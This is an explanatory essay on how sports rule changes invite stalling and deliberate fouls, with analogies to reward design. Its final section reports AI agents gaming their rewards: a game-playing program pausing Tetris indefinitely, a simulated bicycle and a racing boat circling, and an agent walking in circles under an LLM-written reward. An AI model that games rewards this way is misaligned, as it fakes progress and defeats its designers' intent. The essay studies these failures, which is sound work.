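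In February 2013 the executive board of the International Olympic Committee recommended dropping wrestling from the Games starting in 2020. FILA changed its president and in May adopted new rules, with two three-minute periods, a single running score across both, and no ball draw. In September the committee voted to reinstate wrestling.

FILA also made takedowns more valuable. *Whole-Body Mechanics of Double-Leg Attack in Elite and Non-elite Male Freestyle Wrestlers* reports that their value rose from one point to two or four, and suggests that this could explain a rise in attacking wrestling. This is reasonable, but the paper studies how wrestlers move and doesn't test the explanation. The new format, running score and passivity rules also arrived at about the same time.

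Raising the value of a takedown makes penalties matter less by comparison. A wrestler who leads by one point because the referee called the opponent passive can lose that lead to a single takedown, so it is less safe to stop attacking and protect the lead. The change doesn't necessarily make attacking more worthwhile, though, because a counter can also score more.

### Thirty seconds to score

In freestyle, FILA replaced the draw with an activity period. After a warning, the referee names the passive wrestler, who then has 30 seconds to score. If neither wrestler scores in that time, the opponent gets a point. If the first two minutes of a match are scoreless, the referee has to name one of the wrestlers as passive.

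As with soccer's throw-in countdown, an official decides when to start the count, and the penalty is automatic if time runs out. This works well against faked activity, because a wrestler who has been named passive needs points, and looking busy won't earn any. But it also gives an odd incentive to his opponent, who has supposedly been the more active of the two and can now earn a point by defending for half a minute.

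The rule that the referee must call one wrestler passive after two scoreless minutes is harder to defend. Both wrestlers may have attacked well and defended better, or both may have done nothing, but the referee still has to blame one. This is fairer than drawing a ball if the referee can tell even slightly who has done less, but a wrestler has more reason to feel cheated by a referee's decision than by a random draw.

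Stalling is a harder problem in Greco-Roman wrestling. *Physical Fitness Differences between Freestyle and Greco-Roman Junior Wrestlers* notes that the style allows only upper-body moves, so two strong wrestlers can lean chest to chest for a long time without either finding an opening. Referees have therefore ordered one wrestler down onto the mat, while the other starts on top and tries to turn or lift him.

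The ordered position gets past the standing stalemate, but it can also lead wrestlers to spend the standing part competing for the referee's favour so that they get the top position. The federation, by then renamed United World Wrestling, removed the ordered position after the 2016 Olympics to keep wrestlers on their feet. Referees still penalised passivity, but the penalty no longer created a good chance to score. The position returned in 2018.

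Its return made each passivity call worth more, since the opponent got both a point and the top position. If the referee called each wrestler passive once and nobody scored otherwise, the match ended 1–1 and the wrestler who had received the later point won, so the order of the referee's calls decided the result.

### Rules that depend on who is refereeing

The best argument for judged penalties is that referees can punish conduct that a timing rule can't define, such as gripping only to smother the opponent or attempting a throw without meaning to finish it. Under the 2026 rules, judoka may use several unconventional grips if their attitude is positive, but receive a penalty (shido) for the same grips if it is defensive. Banning these grips entirely would have prevented good throws as well as stalling.

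The IJF still needs detailed rules alongside referees' judgment. Its list of minor offences has more than 30 numbered entries, with photographs of legal and illegal grips. Many entries have the referee check something visible, such as whether a hand is still holding the jacket, rather than judge the athlete's attitude. The 2026 rule on delays during stoppages does the same. France Judo's *Mise à jour des règles IJF 2026* (2026) lists slow returns to the starting position and long adjustments to hair, jacket or belt, with one warning before a shido. The contest clock is stopped during these delays, so the athlete gets extra rest without using up contest time.

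Referees also differ in how strictly they apply the same rules. Knoester took until the second day in Paris to get used to how quickly officials gave shidos. She wanted stricter refereeing in Australia because its athletes kept getting disqualified when they competed abroad. British Judo told its referees to apply the new time-wasting penalty in full at its highest level of competition and "only sparingly" below that. There are good reasons to be gentler with beginners, but athletes who start under lenient referees learn habits that will later make them lose contests.

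When penalties count for less, scores count for more, and referees have to judge those too. In October 2026, the Japanese newspaper Daily Sports (2026) reported that Keiji Suzuki, Japan's men's coach, had criticised how referees were awarding the restored yuko. He thought many of the decisions conflicted with the aim of making judo attractive, and coaches from other countries agreed. One complaint was that athletes couldn't tell why they had lost.

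## Deliberate penalties that run down the clock in American and Australian football

A team benefits from fouling deliberately when the time or possession it gains is worth more than what the penalty takes away. Basketball teams, for example, gave up one free throw to get the ball back. American football usually punishes fouls in yards, and late in a close game a few seconds can be worth far more than a few yards.

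### Five yards for eight seconds

The team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. When the defence fouls, the offence can usually take the penalty yards and replay the down, or decline the penalty and keep the result of the play. Either way, the time the play took is normally not put back on the clock.

In the 2012 Super Bowl, the final of the National Football League (NFL), the New York Giants led the New England Patriots 21–17 with 17 seconds left. The Patriots, 56 yards from the touchdown they needed, threw an incomplete pass that took eight seconds. The Giants had twelve defenders on the field instead of eleven. The penalty moved the Patriots five yards closer but left them only nine seconds, enough for one more play, which failed.

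Wasserman (2014), in *Football and the Infield Fly Rule*, sees no indication that the Giants did this on purpose, and the twelfth man seems to have been running off the field. But one former NFL defensive coach had designed a play for this situation, with up to three extra defenders. According to Graves (2024), in *Oregon exploited a loophole in its win over Ohio State*, the Philadelphia coach Buddy Ryan had already sent out 14 players for a punt in 1989, partly to use up time, and made sure afterwards that everyone knew.

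An incomplete pass against eleven defenders would also have taken about eight seconds. The foul makes the play more likely to fail, and the lost time keeps the offence from getting a full second chance. Suppose the offence has time for two plays, each with a 5 per cent chance of a touchdown against eleven defenders. The leading team then loses 9.8 per cent of the time. If extra defenders cut the chance on the first play to 1 per cent, and the five-yard penalty raises the chance on the second to 5.5 per cent, the leading team loses 6.4 per cent of the time.

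The NFL changed its rule for the 2012 season so that officials stop the play before it begins if the defence has more than eleven players in its formation just before the snap, the pass back that starts each play. The defence loses five yards and no time runs off the clock, so it gains nothing from the foul. The rule also penalises innocent mistakes, but Wasserman points out that this does no harm, because nobody has a good reason to line up with twelve defenders.

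### Wisconsin's offside kickoffs

College football accidentally created a similar incentive to take penalties to run down the clock. Baylor Athletics' *NCAA Football Rules Changes* (2006) lists two changes the NCAA made that year to shorten games: starting the clock as soon as a player kicked off, and starting it earlier after the ball changed hands.

That November, Wisconsin scored against Penn State with 24 seconds left in the first half. Nearly all its players then ran offside on the kickoff, which meant kicking again, and they did the same on the second kick. The third kickoff was legal, but only four seconds remained, and the half ended during the return. Biertempfel (2006), in *Badgers’ ploy exploits new rule vs. PSU*, quotes Wisconsin's coach, Bret Bielema, as saying of the tactic, "It was something that we had practiced."

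The referees already had the power to act against any "obviously unfair act", and the NCAA's rules interpreter, John Adams, thought they should have used it after the first kick. They gave no extra penalty, but they warned both teams that the clock wouldn't start if the third kick was offside, which removed the reason to go offside deliberately again.

The NCAA repealed both clock changes in 2007. Wisconsin's trick was probably a minor reason, since coaches had been criticising the kickoff rule all season. The NCAA News' *Football group adjusts timing rules to gain balance* (2007) reports that the changes had helped cut 14 minutes from games, but that the rules committee thought games had lost too many plays. In *NCAA Football Rules Committee*, the committee puts the loss at about 16 plays a game. It mentions "difficult situations" at the ends of halves only when discussing the kickoff rule,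 which it says hadn't achieved its purpose anyway. The committee looked to save time during pauses instead, such as by cutting 30 seconds from each team timeout in televised games.

After the repeal, the clock started when a receiver touched the ball, so the return of an offside kick could still use up several seconds before the teams kicked again. Another 2007 change protected the receiving team better by letting it add the penalty yards to the end of its return instead of having the other side kick again. With that option, Penn State could have taken the ball after the first kick, with about 14 seconds left. The committee adopted the change to save time on repeated kicks and didn't mention deliberate fouls in its published explanation.

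### Oregon's twelfth defender

College officials still let play continue when the defence had a twelfth man, more than a decade after the NFL had stopped doing so. In October 2024, Oregon led Ohio State 32–31 with ten seconds left and Ohio State at Oregon's 43-yard line. *NCAA closes loophole that allowed Oregon to purposely induce late penalty* (Peterson, 2024) describes how Oregon defender Dontae Manning walked onto the field as a twelfth man just before the snap. The pass fell incomplete, and the penalty gave Ohio State five yards, but the play used four seconds. On the next play, Ohio State's quarterback ran to the 26-yard line and slid down a second too late to stop the clock. If officials had put the four seconds back, Ohio State could have tried a winning field goal from about 43 yards.

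Wasserman had predicted that a defence leading by three points or fewer wouldn't use this tactic, because the five yards would make a winning field goal easier. Oregon led by only one point when it was penalised. But even after the penalty, Ohio State was about 55 yards from the goalposts, a long kick for a college player, so the five yards helped Ohio State less than Wasserman's general argument suggested.

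Oregon's coach, Dan Lanning, said two days later that "this was obviously something we had worked on", but Graves notes that he wouldn't say outright whether he had ordered it. Steve Shaw, the NCAA's football rules editor, was already preparing a response, which he issued on 16 October, four days after the game.

A new interpretation in the *2024 NCAA Football Play Interpretations Bulletin* (Shaw, 2024) lets the offence have the clock reset to the time at the snap if twelve or more defenders take part in a play after the two-minute timeout in either half. The offence can do this even if it declines the five-yard penalty, so a team that gains ten yards against twelve defenders can keep those yards and get its time back. Officials don't reset the clock if the extra defender was trying to leave and didn't influence the play.

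In the earlier example, resetting the clock would give the offence one play with a 1 per cent chance of a touchdown, then two with a 5.5 per cent chance each. The leading team would lose 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent if it defended legally. The foul would hurt the leading team whether the coach planned it or miscounted, so officials wouldn't have to work out which. They would still have to decide whether the twelfth man affected the play, but they can see where he was and what he did.

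A reward designer could likewise cancel whatever reward a system gained from a forbidden action, without establishing why the system took it. The designer would still have to detect the action, which is usually harder than counting the players on a field.

The NCAA had used a clock reset before, but only for a different foul. In 2018, California's defenders protected a lead by grabbing North Carolina's receivers at the snap. The committee then told officials to treat blatant holding as unsportsmanlike conduct and put the time back. Officials had to recognise an unfair act "designed to take time off the clock". The instruction didn't cover extra defenders, a foul that later gave Oregon much the same benefit. The 2024 interpretation is also limited to one kind of foul, so a coach may find another that runs down the clock.

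### Fouls before the snap

In the NFL, teams with a lead found that they could waste time without running a play. If the offence fouled before the snap while the clock was running, the clock could start again as soon as the referee declared the ball ready. The offence could then wait and foul again. New England's coach, Bill Belichick, used this tactic in the 2019 season. Tennessee's coach, Mike Vrabel, then used it against him in the playoffs and ran off nearly two minutes, according to *How the NFL is closing a ‘loophole’ that Bill Belichick gleefully exploited* (2020).

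The usual five-yard penalty was a poor deterrent because these teams were about to punt, or kick the ball away to their opponents. A punter fairly close to the opponents' goal line risks kicking the ball into the end zone, which gives the opponents a better starting position. Moving him back five yards gives him more room. Football Zebras (2020) reports that in every case in 2019, the defence didn't want to give the punter that room. The foul could therefore be worth committing even without the time it used.

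In May 2020 the NFL's owners approved a patch that keeps the clock stopped until the next snap when the offence commits a foul before the snap in the fourth quarter or overtime, but only if the defence accepts the penalty. Football Zebras objected that the defence still had to choose between saving time and denying the punter five yards, and proposed a 15-yard penalty for a second such foul. The college rule on twelfth defenders avoids this choice by separating the clock reset from the yards.

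Restarting the clock after a foul can also favour either side. Wasserman worried that trailing defences could foul to stop the clock without using a timeout in the last five minutes, when it didn't restart until the next snap. He suggested letting it restart before the snap, except in the last minute. That would have stopped trailing teams from gaining time, but it would have let leading offences use Belichick's tactic for another four minutes. A rule that treats both sides' fouls alike is unlikely to solve both problems.

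### Injuries that stop play

A player can also stop the game by pretending to be hurt. In college football, defences have done this to rest or substitute players when the offence hurries from one play to the next, much as soccer goalkeepers sit down to give their team a break. Since 2025, a team has lost a timeout if medical staff come on to treat its player after officials have placed the ball for the next play. If it has no timeouts left, it loses five yards.

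Like soccer's injury rule, this one applies to both real and faked injuries. But a player can avoid the charge by going down before officials place the ball. Fewer stoppages after that point would therefore be weak evidence that players had stopped faking, unless the number of stoppages before it stayed the same.

### Giving away points in Australian football

In Australian football, a goal is worth six points and a near miss, called a behind, is worth one. A defender can concede a behind by taking the ball over his own goal line, which is known as rushing a behind. The opponents get a point, but his team gets the ball back and restarts play with a kick.

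In 2006 the Australian Football League (AFL) let players take the kick that restarts play after a behind without waiting for the goal umpire to finish waving the flags that signal a score. Kendall and Lenten believe this encouraged players to rush more behinds over the next two years (*When Sports Rules Go Awry*, 2016). Sydney's coach, Paul Roos, made the same connection at the time, calling the quick restart "an offensive weapon" in the AFL's *Hold fire on rushed behinds* (2008).

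The available counts can't confirm this. The AFL's *Matthews calls for rush on deliberate behinds rule* (2008) gives 2.0 rushed behinds a game in 2007 and 2.4 in 2008. Other league articles give the same figures per side, or count only deliberate rushed behinds. More importantly, the figures begin a year after the rule change, so they can't show whether the change started the rise.

Two incidents in 2008 drew attention to the tactic. Richmond's Joel Bowden was protecting a six-point lead over Essendon when he twice took the ball back over his own line instead of kicking it into play. Richmond conceded two points but used up time, and won by four. According to the AFL's *The world turned upside down*, Roos worked out that the opponents could respond by deliberately giving away a 50-metre penalty, which would move the ball too far from the line for Bowden to do it again.

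Hawthorn then rushed 11 behinds in the grand final and beat Geelong. Each rushed behind got a defender out of trouble and gave his team the ball, so running down the clock was probably not the main purpose. Afterwards, 13 of the 16 clubs told the league they would keep using the tactic unless the rule changed, according to the AFL's *New rushed behind rule for NAB Cup*.

The league had already tried awarding three points in pre-season matches, but people at the clubs disliked changing the scoring system. In 2009 it banned the tactic instead, giving the opponents a free kick right in front of goal if a player rushed a behind under no pressure. That raised the penalty from one point to almost six, but only if the umpire decided the player hadn't been under pressure, and umpires had to give him the benefit of the doubt.

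The AFL's *Defenders on alert over rushed behinds says league* (2015) gives these averages for all rushed behinds, deliberate or not:

| Season | Rushed behinds per game |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 6.0 |
| 2009 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 4.6 |
| 2011 | 4.4 |
| 2012 | 4.6 |
| 2013 | 4.8 |
| 2014 | 5.0 |
| 2015 (part) | 4.8 |

The drop of 2.2 in the first year was close to the 2.4 a game that the league had classed as deliberate in 2008, so the ban seems to have worked very well at first. By 2014 more than half of the drop had disappeared, yet umpires gave only two free kicks for the offence all season. Mark Evans, the league's football operations manager, thought players had become better at disguising their intent. In a borderline case in 2015, Fremantle's Nick Suban received a pass with an opponent running at him and knocked the ball over the line. The league said the umpire was right to allow it.

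For 2017 the league told umpires to rely more on what they could see. According to the AFL's *Conclusion to JLT Series* (2017), players could no longer rush a behind from more than nine metres out, or when they had time and space to dispose of the ball. Any pressure had to be physical and immediate, and umpires were to judge it on "fact, not perceived".

### Repeal, restored time or a ban

The AFL could have repealed its rule change by making players wait for the flags again, one of the seven options in its *Rushed points under scrutiny* (2008). This would have made rushing a behind less useful for launching an attack, but Bowden would have wasted just as much time. Repeal also gives up whatever the original rule achieved, such as the 14 minutes college football had saved.

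Restoring lost time would have dealt with Bowden's stalling but not with Hawthorn's tactic, because Hawthorn's main gain was possession. Another of the seven options would have suited Hawthorn's tactic better: umpires would have bounced the ball a set distance from goal, so that both teams had to compete for it again. Umpires wouldn't have needed to judge intent, but a defender under real pressure would have lost a way to relieve it, which was one of Roos's objections to changing the rule.

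Putting time back on the clock works best when officials know when the foul happened and the fouling team gained mostly time from it. In the 2013 Super Bowl, Baltimore's punter ran around his own end zone for eight of the last 11 seconds, deliberately giving up two points, while his teammates illegally held the opponents. Officials didn't call the holding, and the penalty for it would have been the same two points. Wasserman thinks a team should be free to give up the points, because the opponents can try to tackle the punter sooner. But he suggests resetting the clock to the moment of the first hold, which would have left about ten seconds to play.

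## Points systems that reward playing for time in hockey and soccer

On 25 June 1982, West Germany took a 1–0 lead over Austria ten minutes into a World Cup match in Gijón, Spain. That score would send both teams into the next round, so they spent much of the remaining 80 minutes passing the ball around in their own halves. The incentive to stall came from how the tournament decided which teams advanced. To remove an incentive like that, rulemakers have to change what results are worth or what teams know about the results of other matches.

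### Why 1–0 suited both teams

A win earned two points and a draw one. The top two of the four teams went through, with goal difference separating teams on equal points. Algeria and Chile had played their last match the day before, so West Germany and Austria knew exactly what they needed. Kendall and Lenten give the table before kick-off:

| Team | Matches left | Points | Goals for and against | Goal difference |
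|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 4 | 3–0 | +3 |
| Algeria | 0 | 4 | 5–5 | 0 |
| West Germany | 1 | 2 | 5–3 | +2 |
| Chile | 0 | 0 | 3–8 | −5 |

If West Germany won, it would join Austria and Algeria on four points, and the margin would decide who went out:

| Result | Teams that go through |
|---|---|
| Austria wins, or a draw | Austria and Algeria |
| West Germany wins by one or two | West Germany and Austria |
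| West Germany wins by three | West Germany, plus Austria or Algeria depending on goals scored |
| West Germany wins by four or more | West Germany and Algeria |

At 1–0, a second West German goal would have changed nothing, and attacking for it risked an equaliser that would have knocked West Germany out. If Austria attacked, it risked conceding two more goals and being eliminated. An equaliser would have won Austria the group, but there was little benefit in that, because the group winner had to play England and the hosts, Spain, in the next round, while the runner-up played France and Northern Ireland.

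FIFA found that neither team had broken a rule, though many spectators thought the match was fixed. The teams may not have needed an agreement. Kendall and Lenten describe what happened as tacit collusion, in which each side does what suits both without arranging it. Not everyone stopped trying, however. In the 77th minute the Austrian Bernd Krauss broke into the penalty area and forced a desperate clearance.

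Awarding three points for a win wouldn't have helped. Austria and Algeria would have started the day on six points and West Germany on three, so a West German win would still have left all three level.

### What simultaneous matches can't prevent

From 1986, FIFA scheduled the last two matches in each World Cup group at the same time. The points for each result stayed the same, but teams no longer knew the other match's final score while they played. If Algeria had been playing Chile during the Gijón match, a three-goal Algerian win would have eliminated Austria at 1–0, so Austria couldn't have relied on that score until both matches ended.

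The patch fails when a score suits both teams whatever happens in the other match. Before the last matches in their group at the 2004 European Championship, Sweden and Denmark had four points each, Italy had two and Bulgaria had none. If Italy beat Bulgaria while Sweden and Denmark drew, all three would have five points. The tie-break used only the matches among those three teams. Those matches would all be draws, so the goals scored in them would decide which team went out.

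Italy had drawn 0–0 with Denmark and 1–1 with Sweden, so it had one goal in the matches that counted for the tiebreaker. A 2–2 draw between Denmark and Sweden would give Sweden three and Denmark two, putting both ahead of Italy whatever its result against Bulgaria. The match finished 2–2, and Italy was eliminated despite beating Bulgaria. Both Scandinavian teams denied colluding. Kendall and Lenten suggest using goal difference across the whole group instead. Italy could then have overtaken Denmark by beating Bulgaria by three goals, so a draw would have been less safe.

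The 2026 World Cup brought back the problem of teams knowing earlier results, because the eight best third-placed teams also advanced and the groups finished on different days. Austria and Algeria went into their last group match knowing that a draw would send them both through and eliminate Iran.

Players don't always follow incentives, even when everyone has spent the week discussing them. Skretta (2026) reports in *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* that Algeria looked content to run out the clock at 2–2. But with about a minute of stoppage time left, Riyad Mahrez scored for Algeria, and Austria survived only because Sasa Kalajdzic equalised moments later. Mahrez's goal was arguably against Algeria's interests, because a win would have earned it second place and a match against Spain, the European champions, while the draw left it third, with a potentially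 easier match against Switzerland.

A team that others are stalling against can also benefit from knowing what result it needs. At the 1999 Cricket World Cup, Australia needed 111 runs to beat the West Indies and took 88 balls to score the last 24. Australia wanted the West Indies to qualify ahead of New Zealand because teams carried their points against fellow qualifiers into the next round, and Australia had lost to New Zealand. A slow defeat was better for the West Indies' net run rate, which was the tie-breaker. But New Zealand played Scotland the next day, knew how fast it had to win, and just managed it. Kendall and Lenten note that nobody has proved the two captains cooperated.

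### A point for losing in overtime

The National Hockey League (NHL), the top ice hockey league in North America, gave teams a reason to play for a tie while trying to get rid of ties. Until 1999 it awarded two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Games level after 60 minutes went to five minutes of overtime, in which the first goal won. *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)* (Shmanske and Lowenthal, 2007) explains that the league thought teams played overtime too cautiously because they feared losing the point they already had.

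From the 1999–2000 season, a team that lost in overtime kept one point, so it could try to win without risking that point. The league also cut the number of skaters on each side in overtime from five to four, which left more room to attack.

But the new rule also made reaching overtime worth more, on average, than finishing in regulation. A game that ends in regulation gives the two teams two points in total, so equal teams expect one point each. If overtime produces a winner, the total is three points, and they expect 1.5 each. At first, more than half of overtimes still ended in ties, so teams that reached overtime averaged only about 1.22 points. That average rose to 1.5 when the league introduced shootouts in 2005–06, because every overtime game then had a winner.

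Suppose two equal teams are level near the end of regulation, and the next goal would probably settle the game. The table shows what a team gains by scoring that goal and what it loses by conceding it, compared with going to overtime:

| Points system | Expected points from overtime | Gain from scoring | Loss from conceding | How much likelier scoring must be than conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
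| Before 1999 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equally likely |
| 1999 rule, with ties | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.6 times |
| 1999 rule, with shootouts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 times |
| Three points for a regulation win | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Equally likely |

With shootouts, a team benefits from opening up the game only if it is more than three times as likely to score the next goal as to concede it. Otherwise both teams do better by waiting.

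*Fit to be Tied* (Abrevaya, 2004) tested the effects of the 1999 changes. Abrevaya used 7,821 regular-season games from 1995–96 to 2001–02, according to Purdue News' *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (2002). Overtime improved as the league had hoped, with shots on goal rising from 3.97 to 5.46 per overtime and the share of overtimes ending in a tie falling from 71.1 to 55.5 per cent. But the share of games that reached overtime rose from 19.8 to 22.2 per cent.

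Multiplying these figures gives the share of all games that ended in ties, which fell from 14.1 per cent to 12.3 per cent. If no more games had gone to overtime than before, it would have fallen to 11 per cent, so the extra overtime games cancelled more than two-fifths of the reduction that would otherwise have occurred.

The overtime figures can't separate the effect of the extra point from the effect of having fewer skaters. The evidence on regulation time is clearer because the league didn't remove any skaters there. A rise this large in overtime games is also unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, though other changes in those years, such as in how evenly matched the teams were, may have contributed.

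*The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey* (Longley and Sankaran, 2007) offers a model in which some teams shouldn't defend late in a tied game, such as a team four or five times as likely as its opponent to score next. Abrevaya's model, by contrast, implied that all teams should defend in that situation.

The incentive to play for time also depends on the opponent. The NHL's two conferences fill their playoff places separately, so giving a point to a team from the other conference does a team almost no harm. *Overtime! Rules and Incentives in the National Hockey League* (Easton and Rockerbie, 2005) uses a model to predict that teams earn more points on average in games between conferences. Carleton University reports that more of these games end in ties, and cites work by Gabriel Desjardins showing that teams score few goals in the last minutes of tied games.

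Hockey coaches have spoken openly about playing for the point. Peter DeBoer, then coach of the San Jose Sharks, told the Press Herald that any coach whose team was tied in the last ten minutes would start thinking about securing a point. Jon Cooper of Tampa Bay agreed that both teams played for the point, and described the resulting play as "chip it in, chip it out".

Economists recommended giving three points for a win in regulation, so that every game would be worth three points in total. Swiss hockey adopted this system in 2006–07, along with the NHL's overtime rules. It removes the bonus for reaching overtime, as the last row of the table shows, but it doesn't reward attacking. Equal teams can expect the same number of points whether or not a game goes to overtime, as in the NHL before 1999, and a coach who dislikes risk may still prefer to wait.

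An NHL team earns a point for reaching overtime and keeps it even if it then loses. In reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping avoids this mistake by making interim rewards cancel out over a whole run.

### Three points for a win

Soccer's best-known change to its points system raised the value of a win from two points to three, while a draw stayed at one. Hoping to encourage attacking play, England's league made the change in 1981, and several other European leagues followed in 1995.

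Suppose a match is level near the end, and a team can attack in a way that raises its chance of scoring a winner by *p* and its chance of conceding one by *q*. If a win is worth *W* points, attacking pays when

*p* × (*W* − 1) > *q* × 1.

Suppose a level team can settle for a draw, worth one point, or attack, which wins the game with probability *p*, loses it with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves it drawn. If a win is worth two points, attacking raises the team's expected points only when *p* is larger than *q*. Raising a win to three points lowers that threshold to half of *q*, so the team gains from taking many more risks.

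The reform that encourages level teams to attack also encourages a team that is one goal ahead to stall. If the leader concedes an equaliser, it loses *W* − 1 points, which is one point under the old system and two under the new one. If wasting time or committing a cynical foul cuts the chance of an equaliser by five percentage points, the benefit therefore doubles from 0.05 points to 0.1.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied how Spanish teams responded to the third point for a win. They used the same teams' matches in the Spanish cup as a control group, since a knockout competition awards no league points. Comparing only league matches before and after the change would have mixed its effects with those of everything else that changed over those years. If fouls rose by more in the league than in the cup, the difference was probably due to the third point.

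Teams put more effort into attacking but also committed more fouls, and the number of goals didn't change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance also suffered, and teams that fouled more drew smaller crowds at away games.

Their league data came from 1994–95 and 1998–99, a gap meant to give teams time to adjust. In *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2009) object that by the later season referees had to send players off for dangerous tackles from behind, which alone could have changed the figures. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a change to the laws of soccer would have affected cup matches too.

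Del Corral and colleagues instead compared 1994–95 with the very next season, the first with three points, when no other rules changed. They counted red cards, which they treated as a visible sign of a wider set of tactics that included time-wasting:

| State of the match for the offending team | Red cards per match, 1994–95 | Red cards per match, 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
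| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The rise among winning teams is expected from the arithmetic, and it remained after the study controlled for the teams, the referee, the minute and the score. But it amounts to only about 27 red cards in one season and 60 in the next, and the study had no control competition. The study is most useful as a check on the Spanish cup comparison, because its result is in the same direction and it has different weaknesses.

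Del Corral and colleagues review research on other countries, which found mixed results. In Portugal, favourites scored more goals after the change, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer. In England, the average number of goals per match stayed the same, although the variation around it changed. In Germany, winning teams became more defensive, and both sides had fewer shots. In a theoretical model by Brocas and Carrillo, teams attack more late in a level match but defend more at the start, so they play more defensively on average.

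Researchers also disagree about which teams became more defensive. The Portuguese study found that underdogs did, usually when playing away, but Varela-Quintana, del Corral and Prieto-Rodriguez cite recent theory and evidence that home teams did. The reform may still have reduced draws, since Carleton University reports that leagues have fewer of them when they raise the reward for winning, even though the total number of goals stays about the same.

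A league can give leading teams a reason to keep playing by rewarding more than the result. Super Rugby, a competition for southern-hemisphere clubs, awards bonus points that can depend on a team's scoring or its margin. Kendall and Lenten report that Lenten and Winchester examined the last eight minutes of matches and found that the bonus changed tactics as administrators wanted. A rugby team that is sure to win may still need another score for its bonus. Soccer lacks this incentive because a team that leads by a goal gets no extra points for a second.

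### The goal that counted double

The organisers of the 1994 Caribbean Cup qualifiers tried to guarantee that every match had a winner. Level matches went to extra time, in which the first goal, known as a golden goal, ended the match and counted as two.

Barbados played Grenada on 27 January, according to RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*. Only the group winner would qualify. Grenada had three points and a goal difference of +2, thanks to a golden goal against Puerto Rico, while Barbados had no points and a goal difference of −1. Barbados had to win by at least two goals, because a one-goal win would put both teams on three points but leave Grenada ahead on goal difference, +1 to 0.

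The incentives changed several times in the last few minutes:

- Until the 83rd minute, Barbados led 2–0 and was going through, so it only had to protect its lead.
- In the 83rd minute Grenada made it 2–1. Barbados was still winning the match but was now going out. It attacked for a few minutes without success.
- By the 87th minute Barbados had two ways to qualify. It could score a third goal in the three minutes left, or it could let the match become level and then score a golden goal, which would make the score 4–2. A Barbadian defender, Terry Sealey, deliberately put the ball into his own net.
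- At 2–2, Grenada needed a goal at either end. Scoring against Barbados would win the match 3–2, and an own goal would lose it 3–2, which was also enough to qualify. Barbados had to defend both goals, and did so until the 90 minutes were up.
- In extra time either team could win with one goal. Barbados scored it in the 94th minute and qualified.

By a rough estimate, the own goal made sense. If each team scored once an hour on average, Barbados had about a 5 per cent chance of scoring in the last three minutes, but about a 32 per cent chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time. Grenada could still have scored before full time, but that risk would have had to be far larger for attacking to be the better choice.

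Barbados also planned to stall. Once the score was 2–2, it wanted the clock to run out, even though neither a draw nor the one-goal lead it had just given up would have been enough to advance. As in the NHL, the rules made reaching extra time worth more than a result in normal time.

Grenada's manager, James Clarkson, complained that his players hadn't known which way to attack. FIFA didn't punish Barbados, which had been trying to qualify under the rules as written. FIFA was harsher four years later, when Indonesia's Mursyid Effendi scored an own goal so that his team would lose to Thailand and avoid a harder semi-final. It fined both teams $40,000 and banned Effendi from international soccer for life.

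The organisers dropped the double golden goal after the tournament. Kendall and Lenten think the organisers could have spotted the problem beforehand by running through possible scenarios or simulating matches. It would have been enough to ask which net a team would prefer to score in if it needed to win by two goals and led by one with three minutes left.

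## Time limits and step penalties in reinforcement learning

Game-playing programs and simulated vehicles stalled and went in circles long before anyone applied RL to language models. Designers usually respond by subtracting a small amount of reward at each step or by limiting the length of each run, but both patches can create new exploits.

### Tetris, a bicycle and a boat

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) describes a program Murphy wrote to play games for an old Nintendo console, with no built-in information about any particular game. The program took a short recording of Murphy playing, found numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up as he played, and searched for button presses that would push those numbers higher. It used search rather than RL, but the rising numbers were a proxy for winning, much as a reward is.

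The program was terrible at Tetris and never completed a row. In Tetris, the player packs falling blocks into complete rows and loses when the pile reaches the top. Placing a block earned a few points, which is probably why the program stacked blocks as fast as it could. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

Pausing helped the program play Bubble Bobble better. When it was on its last life and surrounded by monsters, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search found a good sequence of moves. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thinks pausing probably looked like modest progress because a few numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

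The obvious patch was to ban the start button, which pauses the game. Murphy was reluctant because the program seemed to use the button to wait until a good option came along. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead. Replacing pausing entirely with skipping would have ended the Tetris exploit, since the blocks keep falling when the player does nothing.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a reinforcement learning agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave it extra reward for progress towards the goal. According to the online notes *reward shaping* (2021), riding away from the goal carried no penalty, so the agent earned more reward by riding in circles.

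Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 900 metres away, and loses none for moving away. Riding straight there earns 900 points, plus whatever the goal is worth. A lap of a circle 30 metres across takes the agent about 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away, which earns about 30 points. After 30 laps the agent has about 900 points, and it can keep circling to earn more.

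OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar incentive in the racing game Coast Runners, where a boat circled to collect bonus items. DeepMind (2020) explains that these items, green blocks along the track, were extra rewards on the way to finishing the race. The boat and the bicycle both kept moving, but they gained from letting time pass without finishing the task.

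Designers use these extra rewards, called shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance, and so have nothing to learn from. The old mistake still occurs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards for an agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One version paid 0.02 for every step forward, so if the goal is worth 1, fifty steps in any direction earn as much as reaching it. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time.

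### A cost for every step

The usual patch for dawdling is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward at every step. Circling then loses points, which gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, but also a reason to end the run in any other way it can.

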